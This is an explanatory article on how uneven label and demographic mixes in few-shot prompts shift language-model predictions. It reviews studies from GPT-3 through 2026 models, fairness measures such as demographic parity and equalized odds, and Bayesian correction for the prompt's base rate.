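# How the mix of in-context examples biases the decisions of language models

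## What are in-context examples, and in what ways can their mix be uneven?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In-context learning means getting the model to perform a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, the text a person gives it. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by its training, don't change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, gave the method its name. Researchers have since tried it on credit records, incomes and medical images, where a wrong answer can lead to a denied loan or a missed diagnosis. Someone has to pick the few examples, and their mix can be uneven. Most of them may have the same answer, or the men among them may mostly have one answer and the women another. Either imbalance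 can bias the model's decisions in the same direction.

Each solved example in a prompt is called a demonstration, and it consists of an input and its label, the answer the model must choose. A prompt with k demonstrations is a k-shot prompt, and one with none is zero-shot. The GPT-3 experiments typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, because that was how many fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could process at once. Although using demonstrations this way is called "in-context learning", the GPT-3 paper left open whether a model learns a new task from them or recognises one from its training.

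The main alternative is fine-tuning, in which a developer changes the model's weights by training it further on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. Fine-tuning affects how the model responds to every later prompt, whereas demonstrations affect only its response to the prompt that contains them.

### From prompt to prediction

Here is a two-shot prompt for an income decision. The records resemble those in Adult, a census dataset that fairness researchers often use.

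> Decide whether each person's income is high (over $50,000 a year) or low.
>
> Age 45, bachelor's degree, manager, 50 hours a week, male. Income: high
>
> Age 19, high-school graduate, service worker, 24 hours a week, female. Income: low
>
> Age 38, bachelor's degree, sales, 40 hours a week, female. Income:

It has the three parts that Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, use for income and credit decisions: a task description, the demonstrations, and the question. Write x for the last record, C for everything above it and Y for the set of allowed labels. The prediction is then

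ŷ = the label y in Y with the highest p(y | x, C).

*Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) uses that notation. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) states the same rule, and *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) still uses it.

Each label's probability comes from the probability the model gives that word as the next word. Suppose the model gives "high" 0.30 and "low" 0.20, with the rest going to words that are not labels. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.60 and 0.40, so the prediction is "high". *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) scores classification tasks this way. Many commercial models return only text, so *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical images, takes the label from the generated answer.

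Because the formula includes C, changing the demonstrations can change the prediction for the same person, but it doesn't always. With two labels, the model predicts a label whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99, so a modest shift in the probabilities can change only borderline decisions.

### Eight demonstrations, three kinds of unevenness

A prompt might have eight demonstrations instead of two, each about a man or a woman and each labeled "high" or "low". The base rate of a set is the share of its cases that have the positive label, which is whichever label the analyst codes as 1. Here that is "high"; in a skin-cancer task it would be "malignant", so "positive" doesn't mean "good". The base-rate gap is the base rate in one group minus the base rate in the other, here men minus women. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this quantity "base rate parity", which is confusing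 because a large "parity" means a large gap and zero means none.

The same eight places can be filled in many ways:

| Set | Men, high | Men, low | Women, high | Women, low | Base rate | Share of women | Base-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

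Set A is even in every column. Set B is uneven in its labels: six of the eight people have a high income, though men and women have it equally often. Set C has even labels but uneven groups, with six men and two women. Set D has four men, four women, four "high" labels and four "low" ones, but three of the four men have a high income and only one of the four women does, which the totals alone don't show.

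Hu and colleagues describe a set of demonstrations by two numbers, the share from the minority group and the share with one of the two labels. Both numbers are the same for A and D. If both shares are one half in a set of eight, and m men have the label "high", then 4 − m men are "low", 4 − m women are "high" and m women are "low". The base-rate gap, m/4 − (4 − m)/4, rises from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5 as m goes from 0 to 4. At m = 4 every man is "high" and every woman is "low", so sex alone predicts the label perfectly even though the set is balanced by both counts. The word "balanced" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says what is balanced, and its several meanings give different results when people use balancing as a remedy.

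A set can also leave out a group entirely. Some of the prompts Hu and colleagues built split the labels evenly but draw every demonstration from the minority group. The base-rate gap is then undefined, because the missing group has no examples from which to calculate a rate.

The three kinds are not fully independent either. A set's base rate is the average of its groups' base rates, weighted by group size, so when the groups' rates differ, changing who is represented also changes the mix of labels, even if nobody intends it. For example, if the four women in set D were replaced with four more men, and three of those four had high incomes, the same rate as among the original men, the set would hold six "high" labels and two "low".

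Besides sex, Wang and colleagues look at race and age, with two categories each. Eight demonstrations can cover every combination of sex, race and label exactly once. Adding age makes sixteen combinations, so eight demonstrations leave out at least half of them. With a short prompt, a developer therefore has to choose which kinds of evenness to secure.

Counts also leave out the order of the examples. Set A has the same row in the table whether its four "low" cases come at the end or its labels alternate. A model with recency bias would treat the two prompts differently, because it tends to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt.

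### Measuring the gap in the decisions

Base rates and base-rate gaps describe data, whether in the prompt, the test set, or the population that a system serves. Their values can differ between these, so a prompt with a gap of 0.5 may well be used with a test set that has a gap of zero. Researchers use other measures to describe the model's decisions, and two of them appear often.

The demographic parity difference is the absolute gap between two groups in the rate of positive predictions. The equalized odds difference also takes into account whether the predictions were correct. It is the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in the true positive rate (the share of truly positive people whom the model labels positive) and one in the false positive rate (the share of truly negative people whom it labels positive). Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the underlying criterion, equalized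 odds, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires both gaps to be zero. They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only that the true positive rates be equal.

Suppose a model has judged 40 people in a test set, 20 men and 20 women:

| Group | Truly high | Predicted high among these | Truly low | Predicted high among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
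| Women | 5 | 3 | 15 | 3 |

The four quantities are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (10 + 5) / 40 | 0.375 |
| Base-rate gap | 10/20 − 5/20 | 0.25 |
| Demographic parity difference | 13/20 − 6/20 | 0.35 |
| Equalized odds difference | larger of 9/10 − 3/5 = 0.30 and 4/10 − 3/15 = 0.20 | 0.30 |

Some papers report ratios instead of differences. The demographic parity ratio here is 0.30 / 0.65, or about 0.46. A ratio of 1 means no gap.

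A model that gets all 40 people right has an equalized odds difference of zero. Its demographic parity difference is 0.25, the same as the base-rate gap, because it predicts "high" for exactly the ten men and five women who have high incomes. To reduce that difference to zero, it would have to get at least five people wrong. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in demographic parity as a standard of fairness, and *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) repeats the point that the standard rules out perfect prediction whenever the label is correlated with the group.

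They also object that a model can satisfy demographic parity while treating one group carelessly. Suppose the model predicts "high" only for the ten men with high incomes and for ten women with low incomes. Both groups have a positive rate of one half, so the demographic parity difference is zero. But every woman with a high income gets the wrong answer, and the equalized odds difference is 1.

However, equalized odds is not always the right measure, because it treats the recorded labels as correct. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source fairness toolkit, warns that the original labels may be of little use where the historical data are biased. If a bank's loan officers discriminated, for example, a model's agreement with the bank's records of who got a loan does not show that the model is fair. Demographic parity, which ignores the recorded labels, may then be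 the more useful check. A small test set can also make an equalized odds difference look large or small by chance. Only five women in the table truly have high incomes, so changing one prediction among them moves their true positive rate by 0.20.

### Two senses of "bias"

Papers on this subject use "bias" for two different things. One is a preference for a particular label whatever the input. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, call this label bias, and so do Reif and Schwartz. Zhao and colleagues compare it to a weighing scale that is off by a constant amount: the readings are shifted, and one can correct them by finding out what the scale shows when it is empty. Calibration of label scores follows that idea, rescaling the label probabilities to cancel a preference that does not depend on the input. (Statisticians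 also use "calibration" for agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which is a separate matter.)

The other sense is unequal treatment of groups of people. *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of how models choose between software tools, describes social bias as stereotypes that shape a model's outputs and lead to unequal treatment of protected groups. *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models* (Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues, 2023) names both senses, using "label fairness" for differences in performance across labels and "social fairness" for differences in performance across demographic groups.

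Majority label bias is the tendency to predict the label that is most frequent among the demonstrations. Group majority label bias is the tendency to predict, for a given person, the label that is most frequent among demonstrations from that person's group. Xu and colleagues, who coined the second term, define both biases as sensitivities. They measure the first by varying the prompt's base rate and recording how the average prediction on a fixed test set changes. They measure the second by varying the prompt's base-rate gap between groups and recording how the difference between the groups' average predictions changes. Such sensitivity is not necessarily a mistake, since the prompt's base rate may match that of the population the system serves.

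A prompt can cause either bias without the other. Suppose a prompt like set B leads a model to answer "high" for all 40 people in the test set above. This is the most extreme form of label bias, and 25 of the 40 answers are wrong. Both group measures are still zero, because the model answers "high" equally often for men and women, and the true and false positive rates are 1 for both groups. Hardt and colleagues note that a constant prediction always satisfies equalized odds.

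For the reverse case, suppose a test set has 20 men and 20 women, ten of each with high incomes, and a prompt like set D leads the model to predict "high" for 15 men and five women. The model then predicts "high" for 20 of the 40 people, which matches the base rate. If its only errors are predicting "high" for five low-income men and "low" for five high-income women, it correctly classifies 75% of the "high" cases and 75% of the "low" ones, so a check for label preference finds nothing. However, the demographic parity difference and the equalized odds difference are both 0.50.

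Reif and Schwartz measure label preference in two ways. First, they take the model's average probability for each label, giving equal weight to test cases of each true label, and compute how far those averages lie from an even split. Averages of 0.55 for "high" and 0.45 for "low" give a score of only 0.05, even though a model that assigns 0.55 to "high" for every person answers "high" every time. They therefore also measure how unevenly accuracy is spread over the labels, dividing the standard deviation of the per-label accuracies by the overall accuracy. With equal numbers of truly high and truly low cases, the model that always answers "high" scores 1 on this second measure, while the model with 15 men and five women scores 0.

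Unequal treatment can also be defined more strictly than as a gap in rates. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) calls a model socially unbiased if it gives identical responses to identical "hard inputs", such as the financial facts of an application, regardless of any signs of group membership. One test is to change "male" to "female" in a record and leave the rest unchanged. A model might pass this test and still show a demographic parity difference, because the men and women in the data differ in their hours or occupations. Deleting the word from the records doesn't necessarily remove all signs of group membership, since a name, a university or a postal code can also indicate the group.

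The two biases can be hard to separate even when a prompt shifts everyone's probabilities in the same direction. Suppose the model gives "high" a probability of 0.45 for eight of 20 women and two of 20 men, and everyone else is far from the 0.50 threshold. A prompt that adds 0.10 to everyone's probability raises the women's rate of "high" predictions by 40 percentage points and the men's by 10.

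## How far does an uneven mix of labels shift predictions?

The shift ranges from almost nothing to nearly every prediction, depending on the model, the task and what the researchers measured. In the best-known early evidence, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found both majority label bias and recency bias in GPT-3. Later studies of other models found little effect, but a still later study of medical images found that predictions rose steadily with the share of positive examples.

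### Frequency and order in GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. Each prompt had four demonstrations labeled "positive" or "negative". Half the test sentences were positive, so a model without label bias would answer "positive" about half the time. But when one label was more common among the demonstrations, GPT-3 predicted it far too often, and accuracy fell sharply.

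Order could matter more than frequency. After two positive demonstrations followed by two negative ones, GPT-3 predicted "negative" far more often than "positive". After three positive ones followed by one negative one, it predicted "negative" nearly 90% of the time. In another test, Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four demonstrations and tried every order of each set. Reordering the same four demonstrations could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. Large differences remained with 16 demonstrations and could also occur in larger versions of GPT-3.

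Low accuracy didn't mean that GPT-3 was unable to tell good reviews from bad ones. For one prompt, its probabilities for "positive" were too high across the board, so the usual threshold of 0.50 produced many false positives. A threshold of 0.68 would have given an accuracy of 94%. (Contextual calibration, the remedy Zhao and colleagues proposed, corrects for shifts of this kind.)

The same tendency appeared in a fact-retrieval test with no fixed list of labels. GPT-3 saw four completed statements and then had to complete another, such as "Obama was born in". It repeated one of the four demonstrated answers in 50.2% of cases, though one of those answers was correct in only 24.7%. It over-predicted later answers more, by 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points for the first two and 14.3 and 16.1 for the last two. On a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstration to 25.9%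 with one, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the model frequently repeating the one label it had seen.

### Two studies that found robustness

Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?*, objected that this earlier work had not tried a full range of label mixes. They took five open models with 7 to 40 billion weights, trained them to follow instructions, and varied the mix on three datasets:

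- BoolQ has yes/no questions about general knowledge, and each prompt held 50 demonstrations.
- RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, and each prompt held 10.
- COVID-5G has tweets about the theory that 5G radiation causes COVID-19. The labels are misinformation, counter-misinformation and irrelevant, and each prompt held 28 demonstrations.

On BoolQ and RTE, they raised the share of "yes" demonstrations from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, which makes eleven mixes. On the tweets they tried fifteen. They scored each mix by weighted F1. The F1 score for a label combines precision (how many predictions of that label are correct) with recall (how many true cases of it the model finds), and weighted F1 averages the scores according to how common each label is in the test set. Their robustness measure is

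RB@10 = (mixes with a weighted F1 within 10% of the model's best) / (all mixes tested).

A model that stays near its best score whatever the mix gets 100%. These were the results with and without a sentence or two of instructions explaining the task:

| Model | BoolQ, with / without | RTE, with / without | COVID-5G, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama-7B | 64% / 55% | 82% / 73% | 47% / 40% |
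| MPT-7B | 82% / 45% | 64% / 55% | 40% / 0% |
| OpenLlama-13B | 73% / 55% | 91% / 82% | 27% / 20% |
| MPT-30B | 82% / 64% | 100% / 91% | 47% / 20% |
| Falcon-40B | 91% / 55% | 100% / 73% | 53% / 33% |

With instructions, Falcon-40B stayed near its best on ten of the eleven BoolQ mixes and on every RTE mix, including those in which all the demonstrations had the same label. Instructions helped every model on every dataset. They helped most on the most uneven mixes, where leaving them out lowered F1 by about 8% for the 7B models and 28% for the two largest.

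RB@10 compares a model only with its own best score, so a consistently poor model can look robust. About 62% of BoolQ answers are "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would get a weighted F1 of about 0.47. OpenLlama-7B averaged 0.44 with instructions, yet it counts as robust on 64% of the mixes. The result also depends on which mixes the researchers try. Some of the fifteen mixes on the tweets omit one or two of the three labels, so the low figures there may partly reflect more extreme mixes.

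Reif and Schwartz covered many more tasks. They used 197 tasks with two labels and gave 7B and 13B Llama-2 models and a 7B Mistral model eight demonstrations at a time. The more frequent label had four, five, six, seven or all eight of the places. They then computed their two measures of label preference, which they call BiasScore and relative standard deviation (RSD):

BiasScore = ½ Σ | p̄(y) − 1/n |

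RSD = √( (1/n) Σ (acc(y) − acc)² ) / acc

Here n is the number of labels, p̄(y) is the model's average probability for label y, acc(y) is its accuracy on cases whose true label is y, and acc is its overall accuracy.

Neither measure rose much until more than 75% of the demonstrations had the majority label, which means at least seven out of eight. Task performance followed the same pattern, and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to the label mix than base models. The particular examples seemed to matter more than the label counts. Reif and Schwartz compared five sets of eight demonstrations on each task for the smaller Llama-2 base model. RSD averaged 0.38 with the best-performing set for each task and 1.08 with the worst.

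### A steady rise on medical images

Gupta and colleagues' results suggested that newer commercial models were robust. Xu and colleagues tested this on two diagnostic tasks with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which can read images.

In one task, the models judged whether a skin lesion was malignant. The 415 photographs came from the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset, whose labels come from biopsies. Half showed light skin and half dark skin, and about a quarter of the lesions in each group were malignant. Xu and colleagues used 104 photographs for testing and drew the demonstrations from the other 311. In the other task, the models had to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. There were 400 X-rays for possible demonstrations and 100 for testing, with equal numbers of men and women and a pneumothorax in half of each group.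 A program had extracted these labels from radiologists' reports, so they are less certain than biopsy results.

To test majority label bias, Xu and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations fixed and raised the share of positive ones in both demographic groups together. They did this three times, with different demonstrations in different orders. Positive answers rose with the share of positive demonstrations, mostly in a nearly straight line. The exceptions were two results on chest X-rays when every demonstration was positive. Xu and colleagues left out Claude's results on the X-ray task because it declined to answer so many of the questions.

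The test sets are so small that a single changed answer moves the rate of positive predictions by about one percentage point, and only about 26 of the skin lesions were malignant. They are large enough to show a broad trend, especially as the test images stayed the same throughout, but not to establish that the relationship is exactly linear. Xu and colleagues also put several test questions in each prompt to save money, so a model's answer to one image could have affected its answer to the next.

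Each of these prompts began by specifying the response format, and each demonstration listed the possible answers. Stating the options clearly therefore doesn't always prevent a shift.

### How accuracy can hide a shift

The results disagree partly because the studies used different measures. Gupta and colleagues recorded F1, while Xu and colleagues recorded how often the models answered "positive". A model can change many of its answers and still have a similar F1, because a shift towards "positive" corrects some errors and creates others.

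Suppose a test set has 100 true "yes" cases and 100 true "no" cases. With a balanced prompt, a model gets 80 of each right, so it answers "yes" half the time and has a weighted F1 of 0.80. With a prompt whose examples are mostly "yes", it gets 95 of the "yes" cases and 55 of the "no" cases right. It then answers "yes" 70% of the time, but F1 falls only to 0.74. Under RB@10, the model would count as robust to this change.

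In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge to decide whether another model's answers about short videos were acceptable. They took 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and changed only the judge's four demonstrations, each of which showed an answer and a verdict of "yes" (accept) or "no" (reject). They compared the judge's decisions with human verdicts, and another model settled cases where the two human annotators disagreed. The last column below follows from their counts of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers.

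| Dataset | "Yes" demonstrations | Answers the judge accepted | Agreement with human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 68.5% |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 59.0% |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 65.5% |
| NExT-QA | 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 63.5% |
| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64.0% | 69.5% |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4, first set | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4, second set | 66.0% | 70.5% |
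| MSVD-QA | 3 of 4 | 83.0% | 67.5% |

With three "yes" demonstrations, the judge accepted 86% of the NExT-QA answers, while human raters accepted 56.5%. On MSVD-QA, the figures were 83% and 63.5%. Yet the judge's agreement with the human verdicts stayed within the range of the other prompts, so agreement alone doesn't reveal that the judge accepted about 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than the humans did. The imbalance shows in the types of error. On NExT-QA, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected only seven.

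A majority of "no" demonstrations produced no matching drop. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards "yes", and a "no" majority must first cancel that lean. The results with balanced prompts give this idea little support, since the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the human raters did in three of the four cases. Ahmad and colleagues did not record the label probabilities that would test it directly. They also used only one set of demonstrations for each direction of skew, and the set with three "yes" labels had a different mix of question types. Its particular examples, or their order, may explain some of the jump. In a separate test with one demonstration, the judge did accept more answers after a "yes" example than after a "no" example, by 5 points on NExT-QA and 7 on MSVD-QA, but the test used only two examples of each kind.

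Reif and Schwartz's measures avoid the problem with F1. In the invented example above, RSD would rise from 0 to 0.27. However, their averages can still hide a shift, because neither measure records which label the model favors. For each task and uneven mix, they averaged the results from two sets of demonstrations, each with a majority for a different label.

Suppose a model gives label A an average probability of 0.60 when the demonstrations are balanced. With two labels, BiasScore is the distance between this average and 0.50, so it is 0.10. If a majority of A raises the average probability to 0.65 and a majority of B lowers it to 0.55, the two scores are 0.15 and 0.05, and their average is still 0.10. In general, if the existing lean is b and an uneven prompt moves the average probability by s in either direction, the averaged BiasScore is the larger of b and s, so it rises only once the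 shift exceeds the existing lean.

Reif and Schwartz found this pattern, so their results are compatible with a shift that grows steadily from the start, but they don't prove that there was one. With the smaller Llama-2 base model and eight demonstrations, BiasScore averaged 0.077 over the full set of tasks, so shifts of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed. A larger shift in most tasks would probably have shown up.

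Models often favor one label strongly even when the demonstrations are balanced. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested 20 pairs of label words, such as "safe"/"unsafe" and "hot"/"cold", with 200 test sentences for each condition. With eight demonstrations whose labels alternated, Llama-3-8B gave one label at least 80% of the time on 13 of the 18 pairs for which Guo and Yuan could read its answers reliably. Qwen3.5-9B did so on seven of the 20. More demonstrations didn't necessarily help. With 4 to 30 demonstrations, Qwen3.5-9B never answered "safe" for more than 3% of the test sentences, although half of them had that label. A model that always gives the same answer on a balanced test set is right half the time, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from a model that is guessing.

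In one experiment with Llama-3-8B, "true"/"false" prompts with an odd number of demonstrations contained one extra "true" and also ended with "true". Majority label bias and recency bias should both have produced more "true" answers, but the model answered "true" only 28% to 44% of the time, compared with 79% to 91% for even-numbered prompts with ten or more demonstrations. This shows that a small change in the mix can move answers in an unexpected direction. Because the majority was only one example, the result is weak evidence about strongly skewed prompts.

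### Model training, task difficulty and extreme mixes

Differences in measurement can't explain everything. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of multilingual models, includes an experiment much like the GPT-3 one. It uses the same dataset, SST-2, and the same number of demonstrations, and measures the predicted labels directly. The Salamandra team tried every uneven mix of four demonstrations and calculated Cramér's V, a measure of association, between the majority label in the prompt and the label the model predicted. Cramér's V is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the model always gives the majority label.

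| Model | Cramér's V |
|---|---|
| Salamandra 2B, base | 0.33 |
| Salamandra 7B, base | 0.12 |
| Salamandra 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.04 |
| Salamandra 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.01 |

If positive and negative majorities are equally common among the prompts, a V of 0.33 means that switching the majority label changes the rate of "positive" answers by at most 33 percentage points. For the instruction-tuned 7B model, the limit is one point. Both size and instruction tuning reduced the effect, and even the 2B model had almost none after tuning. This agrees with Reif and Schwartz's finding that instruction-tuned models are less sensitive, and here the small effect can't be explained by the two directions cancelling out.

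But instruction tuning can't be sufficient on its own, because the three commercial models that Xu and colleagues tested were also instruction-tuned. Task difficulty may account for the difference. The words of a film review usually make it obvious whether the review is favorable, while a photograph of a lesion may leave real doubt. When a case offers little evidence, even an ideal reasoner would rely more on the base rate. However, the models, the type of input and the number of demonstrations also differ, and none of these experiments varies task difficulty while keeping the model and the label mix fixed.

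Gupta and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. Falcon-40B with instructions had a higher average F1 on RTE than on BoolQ (0.74 against 0.61) and was also more robust there. On the tweets, its F1 was 0.65, slightly higher than on BoolQ, but its RB@10 was only 53%, compared with 91% on BoolQ. So difficulty, as measured by F1, doesn't explain the weaker result with three labels. Additional labels might create more borderline cases whose predictions a prompt can change, but the harsher choice of mixes could also be responsible.

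In *Prompt Balance Matters*, Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B on another task with many possible answers, identifying which sense an ambiguous word had in a sentence. For "bank", an uneven prompt had seven examples of the financial sense, four of the riverside sense and one each of two rarer ones, while an even prompt had one example of each. In English, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.81 with either kind of prompt. In Spanish, it scored 0.70 with the uneven prompts and 0.60 with the even ones. The researchers recommend balanced examples, although the uneven prompts did better in Spanish and Italian. The results are hard to interpret because the uneven prompts also contained more examples, which may be why they did better.

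The evidence is most consistent for extreme mixes. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six base models eight demonstrations of a simple task, deciding whether a description fitted a dog or a cat, and measured accuracy on dogs alone as the number of "cat" demonstrations rose. Measuring dogs alone keeps rising accuracy on cats from masking the decline. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on dogs was 86% with balanced demonstrations, 42% when seven of the eight were cats, and 0% when all eight were. The other five models started lower, at 51% to 70% with balanced demonstrations, and fell to 12% or less with eight cats. When the task had four possible animals and every demonstration had the same wrong label, accuracy fell to zero in all three models tested.

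The drop at seven out of eight matches the point where Reif and Schwartz's measures began to rise. Order also mattered. When Liu replaced the last of eight misleading demonstrations with a correct one with the other label, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. The same replacement at the start of the prompt had no effect.

These collapses are much worse than anything Gupta and colleagues saw in Falcon-40B, which stayed near its best score on RTE even when every demonstration had the same label. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. A line in Liu's prompts looks like "barks, fetches sticks: dog". If all eight lines end in "cat", nothing in this format shows that "dog" is an allowed answer, while a written instruction can. Training and formatting matter too. Two instruction-tuned models still lost between 52 and 87 points on these bare prompts. When Liu put the demonstrations in the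 chat format the models were trained on, the loss for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct shrank to 18 points, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reversed direction. Liu's largest model has 8 billion weights, so it is unclear whether larger ones would collapse in the same way.

### Recent models and prompts with hundreds of examples

Models can now take far longer prompts than GPT-3 could, so a prompt can include hundreds of demonstrations. In *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such prompts with three Qwen3.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B. The models judged whether individual steps in a chain of reasoning were correct, on five tasks such as arithmetic and sorting words. The prompts contained 128 to 1,024 demonstrations, 66% to 95% of them labeled "correct".

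Most of the test cases were also correct steps, so a model could get high accuracy by approving nearly everything. Mo and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on correct steps and the accuracy on incorrect ones. The four models averaged 59.9% across the five tasks, not far above the 50% that a model would score by always giving the same answer.

On a task about tracking objects, 77% of the 689 demonstrations were labeled "correct", as were 77% of the 462 test steps. Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the four models, had an ordinary accuracy of 84.9% but rejected only 42 of the 104 incorrect steps. These figures mean it approved about 89% of all steps, more than the 77% labeled "correct" in its prompt.

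The demonstrations contained enough information to do better. Mo and colleagues gave the same 689 examples to a separate prediction program, which used Qwen3.5-27B only to turn each example into numbers. The program rejected 93 of the 104 incorrect steps and approved about 77% of all steps, in line with the base rate.

Mo and colleagues did not run the same test with balanced prompts, so their result still doesn't measure majority label bias. Qwen3.5-27B might approve too many steps regardless of the demonstrations. The length of the prompts may also have hurt performance, since the other three models did worse with demonstrations than without any across the study's 50 benchmarks. The experiment does show that hundreds of examples don't guarantee that a model will treat the labels evenly.

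*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested a newer commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With a standard few-shot prompt, the model answered "yes" in 304 of 308 cases, though only about half the clauses qualified. On 154 of these cases, removing the demonstrations lowered the rate of "yes" answers from 98.7% to 45.5% and raised accuracy from 53.9% to 92.9%. The demonstrations clearly did harm, but this comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of their label mix, because it removed them altogether instead of changing their labels. The cause could be the label mix, the order of the demonstrations or the question-and-answer format that came with them.

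The 2026 studies show severely one-sided predictions in current models, but they don't establish how much of this an uneven mix of labels causes. None of them varies the mix in prompts to a leading commercial model of that year, or in prompts with hundreds of demonstrations. The closest evidence for commercial models is still Xu and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024.

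## When is following the examples' base rate correct, and when is it an error?

If three quarters of the people a system will judge have high incomes, a model that leans towards "high" in doubtful cases will make fewer errors than one that doesn't. A shift towards the majority label is an error only if it is larger or smaller than the shift Bayes' theorem gives.

### The Bayesian benchmark

For a record x, Bayes' theorem gives p(high | x) = p(x | high) p(high) / p(x), and the same for "low". Dividing the first by the second cancels p(x):

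p(high | x) / p(low | x) = [p(x | high) / p(x | low)] × [p(high) / p(low)]

The left side is the posterior odds, meaning the odds of "high" once the record is known. The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio: how many times more common such a record is among people with high incomes than among people with low ones. The second factor is the odds before anyone looks at the record, which depend only on the base rate π. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

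log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio + log(π / (1 − π))

A change in the base rate therefore adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds. It does not change everyone's decision. These are the resulting probabilities of "high":

| Likelihood ratio | Base rate 25% | Base rate 50% | Base rate 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 40% | 67% | 86% |
| 5 | 63% | 83% | 94% |
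| 20 | 87% | 95% | 98% |

With a likelihood ratio of 2, lowering the base rate from 50% to 25% reduces the probability from 67% to 40% and flips the decision. With a ratio of 20, the probability falls from 95% to 87%, and the decision stays the same. The better answer is "high" when the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate. This threshold is 1 at a base rate of 50% and 3 at 25%, so the answer changes only for people whose ratio lies between 1 and 3. A skewed prompt therefore matters most where the input is weak evidence. This would fit the nearly straight-line shift that Xu and colleagues found on medical images, though they didn't measure how strong the evidence in each image was.

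The same calculation is easier to follow with counts, as *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) argues for Bayesian problems generally. Suppose 250 of 1,000 people have high incomes, and 60% of the high earners and 30% of the others are managers. Then 150 managers have high incomes and 225 don't, so a manager has a high income with probability 150/375, or 40%. Now suppose a developer balances the examples by collecting 500 high earners and 500 others. Among these, 300 managers have high incomes and 150 don't, so the probability becomes 67%. A 50/50 prompt is therefore not neutral, because a model that learns its base rate from the prompt will treat half the population as high earners. Calibration methods that aim for an even split of predictions make the same assumption.

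In this example, a model with the right base rate answers "low" for all 1,000 people and makes 250 errors. A model that assumes 50% answers "high" for every manager and makes 325. But the first model misses every high earner, which would be unacceptable if the label were "malignant" instead of "high". In that case, it is better to keep the probability accurate and lower the threshold for answering "malignant". A 50/50 prompt does something similar by accident. When the true rate is 25%, assuming 50% and using the usual threshold of 0.50 gives the same decisions as using the true rate with a threshold of 0.25. That policy is right only if a missed case is three times as bad as a false alarm.

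### Correcting for the population served

If a model has taken its base rate from the prompt, and the population has a different one, the correction follows directly from the formula. Subtract the log-odds of the prompt's base rate and add those of the population's:

corrected log-odds = model's log-odds − log(π₁ / (1 − π₁)) + log(π₂ / (1 − π₂))

Here π₁ is the base rate in the prompt and π₂ is the base rate in the population. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, addresses the same problem for ordinary classifiers, whose training data may not reflect real-world rates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the version for more than two labels, which multiplies each label's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one.

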